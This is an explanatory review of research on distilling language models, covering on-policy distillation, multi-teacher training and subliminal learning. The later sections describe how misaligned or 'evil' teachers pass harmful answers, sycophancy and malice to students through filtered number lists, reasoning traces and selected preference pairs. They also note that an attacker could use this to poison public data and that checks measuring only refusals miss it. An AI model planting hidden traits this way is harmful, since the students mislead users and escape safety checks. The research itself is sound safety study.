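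Both the teacher and the fine-tuning could make a distilled Llama less safe than Meta's chat version. The 8B student started from a base model, so it had no trained refusals to lose and could learn them only from DeepSeek's examples. The 70B student started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, so the new examples could have weakened its refusals even if the teacher had been perfectly safe.

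Koh and colleagues observed forgetting of this general kind when they trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on 23 mathematics datasets of equal size. The more a dataset changed the model's outputs, the more the model's scores fell on five non-mathematical tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming (rank correlation −0.85). These tests don't measure how quickly refusals disappear.

DeepSeek's results can't show how much of any loss of safety comes from the teacher and how much from the fine-tuning itself. To test this for the 70B student, one could train another copy of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on similar traces from a teacher that reliably refuses harmful requests. Any safety this copy lost would be due to the fine-tuning, and any further loss in DeepSeek's version would be due mainly to its teacher.

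### Repairing a distilled model

Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) suggest another possible cause in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*. Distillation data may contain few examples about truthfulness or ethics, and a small student model may learn mainly the most common patterns. The student can then match its teacher on ordinary tasks but behave worse on questions of truthfulness or ethics.

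Their November 2026 paper proposes a repair for developers who have the student but not its original training data. They collect pairs of good and bad answers, as in preference training, and a substitute dataset that represents the skills they want to keep. The repaired parameters are approximately

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta_{\mathrm{old}} - \beta\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, g$$

The vector $g$ is the gradient of a loss that favours the good answers over the bad ones, and $\beta$ sets the size of the repair. The matrix $G$ measures how much each change to the parameters would affect the model's predictions on the substitute dataset. $I$ is the identity matrix, and the small number $\lambda$ keeps the step from becoming too large.

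If $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, two possible changes that would improve the answers equally, each with a gradient of 1, can still get different steps. The step is 1/10 for a change that would strongly affect the skills to be kept, with a value of 9 in $G$, and 1 for a change that would not affect them at all. The repair therefore mostly makes changes that don't affect other abilities.

For students distilled from GPT-2, the method improved ethical judgment scores by 5.3% to 8.6% and truthfulness scores by 1.6% to 4.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by at most 1.6%. The scores measure how strongly the model favors good answers over bad ones, so an 8% improvement doesn't mean 8% fewer bad answers.

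The largest GPT-2 student had 760 million parameters, and the largest Qwen student, in a second set of experiments, had 1.2 billion. The researchers tested neither refusals nor long reasoning. To repair a distilled Llama this way, a developer would need pairs about harmful requests, and probably a substitute dataset of reasoning traces to preserve its mathematical ability.

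## On-policy distillation: the student writes and the teacher scores

DeepSeek's distilled Llama and Qwen models learned from traces written by a stronger model, so this training gave them no practice in recovering from their own mistakes. The problem grows with the length of the answer. If a student strayed from the kind of text it was trained on at one token in a thousand, it would complete only about one in 200 traces without straying, assuming a length of 5,355 tokens, the average in DeepSeek's data.

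Reinforcement learning lets the student practise on its own attempts, but each attempt earns only one result. A wrong final answer doesn't show which of several thousand tokens caused the error. On-policy distillation combines the student's own attempts with feedback on every token:

| Method | Who writes the answers | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's answers | Teacher | On every token |
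| Reinforcement learning | Student | One result for the whole answer |
| On-policy distillation | Student | On every token |

Researchers published versions of the method in 2023, and Alibaba used it for some of its Qwen3 models. It became much better known in October 2025, when the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *On-Policy Distillation*, an article about its tests of the method on Qwen3 models.

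### How the teacher scores an answer

The student first samples an answer to a prompt, as in reinforcement learning. The teacher then reads the prompt and the answer in a single pass, without writing anything, and computes how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens. The score for the token at position $t$ is

$$a_t = \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x,\ y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\ y_{<t})}$$

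Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ the student, $x$ the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer that the student has already written. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. On average, this reduces the reverse KL divergence between the two models at each position:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x,\ y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x,\ y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v \mid x,\ y_{<t})}$$

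The sum includes every token $v$ that could come next. This is the reverse measure that Tajwar's group used to explain preference training, with the teacher in place of the ideal distribution. It is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probability to every token.

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the student answers with two tokens, "Sydney" and a full stop:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
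|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1.79 |
| Full stop | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

Training makes "Sydney" less likely but hardly changes the probability of the full stop, because the teacher scores the full stop only on how likely it is after "Sydney", even though the answer is wrong. Suppose the student gave its remaining probability of 0.40 to "Canberra" and the teacher gave that word 0.90. Writing "Canberra" would then have scored +0.81, and the reverse KL divergence at the first position is therefore 0.60 × 1.79 − 0.40 × 0.81 = 0.75.

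Thinking Machines Lab gives a real example in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero because the ice melts, but the model treated the question as plain arithmetic. A much larger Qwen3 teacher gave the worst scores to the tokens that began the misleading steps. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from those steps.

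The method needs no reward model or reference answers, and the teacher can score an answer before the student finishes it. The article calls the score "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the student is doing what the teacher would probably do. The method avoids the problem of a stale reward model, which Meta had to manage for Llama 2-Chat, but the student will also learn the teacher's faults.

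### Mathematics scores and computing costs

For the main test, Thinking Machines Lab first trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model by SFT on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts 3, with answers by QwQ-32B. The model then solved 60% of the problems on AIME 2024. The company compared ways of raising that score to about 70%:

| Training stage | AIME 2024 afterwards | Teacher's computation | Student's computation |
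|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 400,000 prompts | 60% | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| More SFT, up to 2 million prompts | About 70% (extrapolated) | 34 | 15 |
| On-policy distillation instead | 70% | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Computation is given in units of $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. On-policy distillation took about 150 training steps and 77,000 prompts. It used about a ninth as much computation as additional SFT if someone else has already generated the teacher's answers, and about a thirtieth if the developer has to generate them.

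These ratios depend on an SFT run that the company extrapolated from smaller runs but never carried out. The gains from more SFT could have stalled earlier or continued for longer. The company also used an 8-billion-parameter teacher, which worked slightly better, but calculated compute as if the teacher had 32 billion parameters, so it overstated how much compute on-policy distillation used.

Alibaba's own results for Qwen3 give a direct comparison with reinforcement learning:

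| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the teacher's text | 55.0 | 55.6 | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better scores with a tenth of the computing time. Neither comparison includes the computing time used to train the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines Lab improved the 8B base model by reinforcement learning, then distilled the improved model into the original base. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its final score, while the distilled copy reached it in fewer than 10. The company attributes this difference to the search for a strategy, which takes up most of the computation in reinforcement learning and which distillation can skip.

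On-policy distillation can work with very few prompts. When the company repeated the last experiment with a single mathematics problem, which the student answered 5,120 times, the student still came close to its teacher's AIME score. The teacher's probabilities gave the student feedback on every step of every attempt, whereas an answer key would have supplied only the final answer.

In *Ask to Distill*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the student write the questions as well as the answers. Before distillation, their 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student averaged 25.7 on six mathematics tests, while its teacher averaged 48.4. Distillation raised the student's score to 43.0 with existing questions and to 41.1 with questions the student wrote. The group then trained a copy of the student to write questions on which the teacher's predictions differed from the student's but still favoured tokens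 that the student rated as plausible. Those questions raised the score to 46.2, in a run where the student and its copy wrote all the text and the teacher supplied only probabilities.

### Restoring chat behaviour from an earlier version

Thinking Machines Lab also wanted an assistant that could answer questions about the company's internal documents. It trained the finished chat model Qwen3 8B, which could not reliably answer such questions, on the documents. It tried mixing in ordinary chat data, which consisted of prompts from Tülu 3 and answers from the original Qwen3 8B.

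| Qwen3 8B | Questions about company documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The model lost almost half its ability to follow instructions when it was trained on the documents alone. Mixing in chat data prevented most of this loss, but no mixture preserved the original IFEval score. With LoRA, the model learned fewer facts and still lost some of its chat behaviour.

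In the last step, the student answered Tülu 3's prompts, and the original Qwen3 8B, its own earlier version, scored the answers as the teacher. This restored four of the six points lost on IFEval. The score for company knowledge also rose by 5 points, although this stage used no documents. The test shows that the method can repair moderate forgetting. It doesn't show whether the method can repair severe forgetting, because Thinking Machines Lab didn't report distilling the model that had fallen to 45%.

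A simpler idea is to run SFT on the model's own answers. The company tried this with Qwen3 32B, and the model's IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate, possibly because any batch of samples differs slightly from the model's average behaviour. The first update therefore changes the model a little, which makes its earlier answers off-policy. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new answers, and training moves it back towards the behaviour of a fixed teacher.

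The Chinese model GLM-5, from February 2026, went through separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, tool use and general tasks. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), GLM-5's developers ended with a distillation pass that used an earlier checkpoint to help the model recover skills it had lost during training.

### Several specialist teachers

Forgetting is also the main reason developers began to train specialists. When one model learns mathematics, programming and web search by reinforcement learning, improving one skill often weakens another. A developer can instead train a copy of the model for each skill and use all the copies as teachers for one student. Lambert and Timbers, in their Interconnects review, add that this also helps with organisation because separate teams can work on separate specialists. Hugging Face points out that the teachers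 are usually the same size as the student and share its base model. They therefore differ from it mainly in their training.

Xiaomi named the method multi-teacher on-policy distillation in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). The model has 309 billion parameters, with 15 billion active per token. Xiaomi began with SFT on millions of examples answered by its own specialised models. It then trained separate teachers by reinforcement learning for search, programming, tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. Programs and an LLM judge checked the answers to problems with known solutions. An LLM judge scored helpfulness and safety against written criteria. Many of the programming tasks came from real software problems reported on GitHub, and Xiaomi synthesised the search tasks.

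In the final stage, the SFT model answers prompts from every domain, and the teacher for each prompt's domain scores the answer. By default, Xiaomi adds an ordinary reward to the teacher's score:

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{d}(y_t \mid x,\ y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\ y_{<t})} + \alpha\, \hat{A}_{\mathrm{outcome}}$$

Here $\pi_d$ is the teacher for the prompt's domain, $\hat{A}_{\mathrm{outcome}}$ measures how good the whole answer is, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. A mathematics answer can therefore score higher for reaching the right result as well as for resembling the teacher's work.

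| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena Hard, difficult prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Arena Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student scored higher than its best teacher on eight of Xiaomi's twelve tests, perhaps helped by the added reward. But it became worse at creative writing, and in web search it closed only a third of the gap with its teacher. Xiaomi trained a safety teacher, but none of the twelve tests measured safety.

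Later models used more teachers and sometimes a more detailed score. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks entirely with multi-teacher distillation. DeepSeek compared the probabilities of every possible next token, because scoring only the token the student wrote is noisy and often made training unstable. In the Australia example, the single-token score is either −1.79 or +0.81, depending on which word the student writes, while the full comparison always gives 0.75.

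The full comparison uses much more memory, and developers disagree about whether it is worth the extra memory. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the full comparison with twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each, which had to take turns on the graphics processors. *Motif 3* (2026) describes choosing the single-token score for a model with seven teachers, although the full comparison was possible. Moonshot AI used nine specialist teachers for a model later than Kimi K2.5, according to the research notes *Kimi K3*.

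### Merging specialists without on-policy training

Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, released in June 2026, also began as several specialist models, but its developers merged them with ordinary SFT. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes one teacher for science, mathematics and competitive programming, one for tool use and software tasks, and one for helpfulness and safety. Microsoft collected answers from several checkpoints of the first two, kept the correct ones and removed only badly formed reasoning. It used LLM judges and simple rules to filter the third teacher's answers for style and structure as well.

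The student trained on the collection four times. Helpfulness and safety made up 33% of the examples but only 2% of the tokens, because reasoning traces are long. Microsoft AI found it important to balance the data by number of examples rather than by number of tokens. A short round of reinforcement learning then improved safety and style and reduced needless refusals. Microsoft AI kept some science and programming problems in that round because reasoning slowly got worse without them.

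MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 without on-policy distillation, so a strong reasoning model doesn't require it. Microsoft didn't compare on-policy distillation with SFT on the same specialists. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that SFT on specialists' correct answers can recover most of the gain if the specialists have stayed close to the student. Text from a closely related model is already nearly on-policy, which also helps explain why related teachers succeeded in Koh's experiments.

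Sometimes most of the work needs no training at all. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, trained five specialists from one Qwen3 model that handles images and text. They calculated how each specialist's weights differed from the base model's and added a fifth of each difference to the base. They then compared this merged model with other starting points for on-policy distillation:

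| Student's starting point | Average before distillation | After 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | 58.1 | 66.5 |
| SFT on all five domains | 65.9 | 69.0 |
| Merged specialists | 67.6 | 69.8 |

Choosing the best specialist for each domain would give a score of 70.9. Merging alone closed about three quarters of the gap between the base model and that score, and distillation closed most of the rest. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines specialists by solving for each layer's weights directly, but this also requires them to share a base model.

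The student's starting point matters most for skills that the teacher learned by SFT. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that a student starting from the shared base had trouble recovering the medical and tool-use skills of SFT-trained teachers. MiMo's web search result fits this pattern, because its best teacher for web search was an SFT model. A likely reason is that the student can't get a score for tokens it never samples.

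### Teaching a constitution to a model that never sees it

In *Dense, on-policy, or both?*, Kirkby and O'Neill (2026) of the model-hosting company Baseten compared several kinds of training signal for alignment. They shortened the constitution that Anthropic wrote to describe how its Claude models should behave, and tried to teach its principles to the student, Qwen3 4B Instruct, without showing it the document. All the training prompts came from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and concerned topics such as violence and privacy.

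| Method | Who wrote the training answers | How the constitution entered |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy self-distillation | Student | A copy of the student had it in its prompt and scored each token |
| Off-policy self-distillation | The copy with the constitution | The copy wrote answers for the student to learn from |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave each answer one reward |
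| SFT on refined answers, two versions | Student model, revising its answers after criticism | Claude or the student model itself judged the answers |

The test used 50 nonsensical questions from BullshitBench, and a panel of three judges scored whether the model objected. One question was how to reorganise code review once developers accepted 100% of an AI tool's code suggestions, given that they currently accepted 64% and the figure was rising by 8 points a quarter. A good answer challenges the assumption that the rise will continue to 100%.

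Only on-policy self-distillation improved on the original model. The resulting model rejected more of the nonsense questions and matched Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger Google model. To check that it hadn't just learned to refuse, Kirkby and O'Neill rewrote another 50 questions so that they made sense. The model refused none of them and stayed about as helpful as before.

The most informative comparison is between the two kinds of self-distillation, which used the same teacher and constitution. The student improved when it wrote the answers itself but not when the teacher wrote them, so the source of the text made the difference. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less controlled, because a different model judged the answers and rewarded tone as well as correctness.

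The evidence is limited to one small model and 50 questions, and with that many questions a rejection rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 points. Kirkby and O'Neill don't claim that the model is now aligned with the constitution, and they can't tell whether it learned a principle or something narrower. The method does have practical uses. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trained its Composer 2.5 model to match a copy of itself that had a hint in its prompt, so that the model would behave as if it had the hint.

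### What the method requires

On-policy distillation needs the probability that the teacher assigns to each token of the student's text. Anyone can compute these probabilities if the teacher is an open-weight model. A company that sells only its model's written answers doesn't supply them, so developers who want to learn from that model have to use its text or its judgments of the student's text instead.

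The two models also need to split text into the same tokens. If the student splits "tokenizer" into "token" and "izer", but the teacher splits it into "tok", "en" and "izer", the teacher has no single probability for "token". *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) proposes comparing the shortest stretches of text that end at the same place in both splits, which here are "token" and "izer". *SimCT* (2026) instead converts both models' predictions into a common set of units.

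Even models from the same family can use different tokens to end an answer. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) describes a small Qwen3 base model whose ending token differed from that of its Qwen3 8B teacher, so the student received a large penalty every time it ended an answer. An artificial penalty on an ordinary word didn't cause the same harm, because the student could switch to other words that the teacher accepted. But the student can't avoid ending its answers, so a developer should make the two ending tokens match before training.

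The student must also already be able to give sensible answers. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restricted training to competition problems that the student currently failed, and accuracy fell in all eight combinations of models and methods they tried. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points when training wasn't concentrated on failures. Training on failures may hurt because, as the ice-cube example suggests, the most likely next token after a wrong beginning may continue the mistake, and the teacher can end up rewarding it.

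A stronger teacher doesn't necessarily improve the student. In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable of several teachers failed to improve a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The teacher's scores have to separate the student's correct answers from its wrong ones, and a teacher that writes very differently from the student may give both low scores. Thinking Machines Lab therefore ran SFT before distillation in its main mathematics test, and trained a model on company documents in the ordinary way before using the earlier version as its teacher.

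## Subliminal learning: traits passed on through unrelated data

A student learns skills more easily from a teacher that shares its base model, but it can also pick up unintended traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that such traits can pass through data with no visible connection to them, such as lists of numbers. The preprint appeared in July 2025, and *Nature* published the final version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

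### An owl preference in lists of numbers

In the main experiment, the researchers used a system prompt to tell the teacher that it loved owls. They then asked it to continue short number sequences, and it replied with lists such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in a strict format. They fine-tuned another copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without the system prompt. Then they asked the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

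According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, did so 12% of the time. Both students had trained only on numbers, so the difference must come from the teacher's preference.

Harmful behaviour was passed on in the same way. A misaligned teacher wrote number lists, and the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. Traits were also passed on through program code.

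The experiment closest to the training of DeepSeek's distilled models used reasoning traces from a teacher that had learned to write insecure code, which had made it misaligned on other subjects too. The teacher solved mathematics problems step by step, and the researchers kept only traces that reached the right answer and showed no sign of misalignment. A student trained on these traces still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students trained on traces from aligned teachers did not.

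Cloud and colleagues read many of the examples and found no trace of the traits. Language models asked to classify the data couldn't detect them reliably either. The best evidence that the signal isn't a hidden meaning is that number lists from GPT-4.1 nano passed a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained a readable hint about owls, Qwen2.5 should have picked it up too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. In the *Nature* version, the condition for transfer is that the teacher and student have the same base model or "behaviourally matched" ones.

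### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. This holds whatever inputs the student trains on.

A simplified version of the argument needs only a little algebra. Let $\delta$ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights. On a given input, that difference changes the output by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly the output responds to each weight. A student that starts at the shared weights and reduces its squared distance from the teacher's output takes the step

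$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta\theta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

where $\eta$ is a positive step size. The product on the right can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher.

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0. Its answer to a question about numbers is $a + b$, and its answer to a question about owls is $a$. A teacher that has learned to favour owls has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so it answers 1 to both questions. A student trained only to match the number answer raises both weights equally until each is 0.5. Its owl answer therefore rises from 0 to 0.5, although it never trained on a question about owls. In a model with different starting weights, raising $a$ might lower the owl answer instead, so the same training would move the student away from favouring owls.

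The group demonstrated the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. A student with the same starting weights as the teacher learned to classify digits after training only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise.

The theorem covers a single step and doesn't predict how strong the effect will be after thousands of them. It also applies to a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas the owl teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) covers that case and shows that, in theory, no other system prompt predicts the teacher's lists as well as the one the teacher had. A student can therefore lower its loss by behaving as if it had that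 prompt too.

### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (June 2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. They repeated the animal experiments, mainly on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, with 10,000 number lists per dataset. They varied the rank of the LoRA addition, which sets how many independent directions training can use to change each weight matrix. Transfer was weak at low ranks, rose to a peak and then fell. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, produced no transfer, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

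The result also depended on the system prompt. This table shows how often rank-32 Qwen students mentioned wolves, compared with a baseline of 8.9%:

| System prompt during training | Tested with Qwen's default prompt | Tested with an empty prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

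The prompts named the model and its maker and called it a helpful assistant. Changing that one line removed most of the preference. Nief and colleagues then switched the LoRA addition on and off at individual tokens. Most of the effect remained when they kept the addition only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and very little remained when they removed it only there. The student had apparently learned to associate the preference with text that appeared in every training example.

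The pattern across LoRA ranks depended on the learning rate. Nief's group had used the same rate for every rank, although low ranks needed higher rates in this set-up. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the rate separately for each rank. Transfer then no longer rose at low ranks, but was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. When trained on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time.

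With 500,000 lists, students acquired a strong preference for cats at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning. Transferring a preference for dogs under full fine-tuning took a million lists. The lists had to be distinct. High-rank students trained on the same 10,000 lists up to 40 times acquired a much weaker preference than those trained on 25,800 distinct lists for two passes. Subliminal learning therefore does not require LoRA, though LoRA greatly reduces the amount of data needed.

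Feng and colleagues explain this by regularisation, meaning any limit on how freely training can change a model. They suggest that a restricted student learns a simple preference more easily than the details of thousands of separate lists, because the preference requires only a small, simple change. When they added a penalty on large LoRA weights to a rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists, its preference for cats rose from 0% to 78%. Developers often restrict training in such ways to protect a model's existing behaviour, but here the restriction led the student to pick up a new preference.

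These figures come from the learning rates that gave the strongest transfer. When Feng's group instead chose the learning rate at which the model best predicted unseen lists, as a developer might, the cat and dolphin preferences still transferred, but the owl and dog preferences stayed weak at every rank.

The finding about system prompts still stands, because Feng and colleagues trained and tested with the same default prompt. Hu's experiments support it, since adding the same 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt in training and testing made transfer much stronger, even in two Llama 3 models that had shown very little before. Training only the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, also produced the effect in both Llama models. The data therefore already contained the information, and transfer had failed in Llama because of how the student was trained.

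### More data make the trait more specific

In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how the effect changes with dataset size. They gave each Qwen2.5 7B teacher a preference for one of 16 animals and trained students on 1,000 to 40,000 number lists generated by that teacher. For each student, they also trained a control on lists from a teacher without the preference. They counted a trait as standing out if the student's gain over the control was larger for the teacher's animal than for any other animal on a fixed list.

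At 1,000 examples, 2 of the 16 animals stood out, and at 40,000 examples 14 did. For plants, the number rose from 2 of 16 at 10,000 examples to 11 at 100,000. Small datasets often produced a preference close to the teacher's, such as one for lions when the teacher had favoured tigers. The group also fixed total training at 60,000 rows and varied only how many were distinct. More distinct examples gave stronger traits, in agreement with Feng's results.

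Student models in other experiments also often shift more towards a related answer than towards the teacher's trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how much training raised the probability of each of 30 related answers. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's trait. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. Someone who tests only for the exact trait can therefore miss a change in the student.

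Dong's group then used a teacher whose system prompt told it to be evil. They put 300 questions to the students and had language models and people judge the answers:

| Students trained on | Unsafe answers, LLM judges | Unsafe answers, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Lists from an ordinary teacher | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 lists from the evil teacher | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 lists | 23.0% | 25.3% |
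| 40,000 lists | 33.7% | 38.0% |

When asked how to make a quick buck, the control student suggested selling unused items online, while the student trained on 40,000 lists suggested online scams. The students were still about as likely as before to begin a refusal in response to openly harmful requests, so a developer who measured only refusals would have found little wrong.

Number lists also passed on skills. A teacher model trained on school arithmetic wrote the lists, and student models trained on them improved on GSM8K and the harder MATH test. Shuffling the lists so that they no longer matched their prompts removed most of the gain.

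Some traits passed between model families. Dong and colleagues told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and excluded all model names from its output. After training on 100,000 examples, a Gemma student ranked GPT as its most likely identity. The same happened with four other identities, at 20,000 to 100,000 examples. Feng's group trained a Llama 3.1 8B student on a million number lists from a Qwen model that favored cats. The student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000, while a Qwen student reached 57% to 80%. Using a teacher from another family therefore greatly weakens the effect for number lists but doesn't rule it out. Dong's group trained all its students with LoRA, which Feng's results suggest makes transfer easier.

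### Preference labels as a carrier

In all these experiments the teacher wrote the text. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had the student write it instead, so that only the judge could introduce a trait. An ordinary Qwen2.5 7B student wrote five number lists for each prompt. The judge, another copy of the same model, scored each list $y$ by how much a trait prompt $s$ raised its probability:

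$$\Delta(y) = \log \pi_J(y \mid s, x) - \log \pi_J(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_J$ is the judge and $x$ is the request for numbers. For the second term, the judge had a neutral system prompt instead of the one about loving cats. The highest-scoring list became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring list became the rejected answer.

DPO on these pairs raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points compared with a control, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it by 7.9 points. Each label could carry only one bit of information. The effect was weakest for pandas, and the animal the judge favoured didn't always show the largest change. The judging was also artificial, because an LLM judge normally writes a verdict about quality. Subtracting the neutral score isolates the trait, which ordinary judging doesn't do.

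Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, removed the subtraction and used ordinary reinforcement learning. Small Llama and Qwen students wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal rewarded each list according to the probability it assigned to that list. Kim and Choi compared pairs of runs whose judges favoured different animals, and established transfer in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, list type and animal pair. The relative probability of the two animals' names typically shifted by only about 7%, and the animal that students chose hardly changed.

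No transfer was detected when the judge came from the other model family. Judges that preferred rude or harsh answers did affect how students answered, so the risk isn't limited to animal preferences. On-policy distillation resembles this set-up more closely than ordinary judging does, because the teacher scores the student's text by the probability it assigns to that text. Kim and Choi cite earlier work in which a misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment that way.

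### Choosing ordinary examples to plant a trait

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed that no model has to write or label anything new. Their method, logit-linear selection, takes an existing preference dataset and keeps the pairs that best fit a chosen system prompt. The score of a pair is

$$w = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$$

with $\Delta$ defined as before, except that the second term uses no system prompt at all. Suppose the trait prompt raises the log-probability of the chosen answer from −40 to −38 and lowers that of the rejected answer from −42 to −43. The two values of $\Delta$ are 2 and −1, so the pair scores 3. The method keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student on them with DPO.

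Pairs selected with a prompt that asked for answers in Spanish made the student answer in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. Other selections gave students a favourite animal or the persona of an evil ruler. The same pairs worked on students from different model families.

The explanation assumes that a model's log-probability for an answer is roughly the product of two vectors, one representing the prompt and answer and the other the system prompt. Almost any answer therefore has a slight positive or negative correlation with any trait. Suppose each selected pair moves the student 0.05 units towards the trait and one unit forwards or backwards at random in an unrelated direction. After 100 pairs, the student has moved 5 units towards the trait and typically about 10 units in the unrelated direction. After 10,000 pairs, the totals are 500 and about 100. This may explain why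 more distinct number lists sharpened the traits in Dong's experiments. Lecture notes from MIT interpret such effects as strengthening tendencies the model already had, not as adding new information.

Hu and colleagues repeated the method with traits that matter more for safety. They used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to score 740,000 pairs from the preference data for Tülu 2.5, and kept 25,000 that fitted a prompt for sycophancy or for malice. All five students, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, showed more of the chosen trait than when trained on random pairs. An attacker could use this method to poison a public dataset without writing a suspicious sentence. Olmo 3's rise in sycophancy suggests that pairs not selected for a trait can also have side effects.

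### Fine-tuning on a sibling model's answers

Two models are siblings if developers fine-tuned both from the same base. A developer who fine-tunes the Llama 3.1 8B base on example answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is training on a sibling's data. The same is true of a developer who merges specialists or distils a model into an earlier version of itself. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 3B are less closely related because they start from different weights, though Dong's group saw a similar effect of data size between those two.

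Text from related models usually does less damage to a student's existing skills, so it makes more sense to test a sibling for unwanted traits before using its answers than to avoid siblings altogether. Removing the answers in which a trait is visible may not be enough. The *Nature* paper recommends that safety evaluations also cover where models and training data came from.

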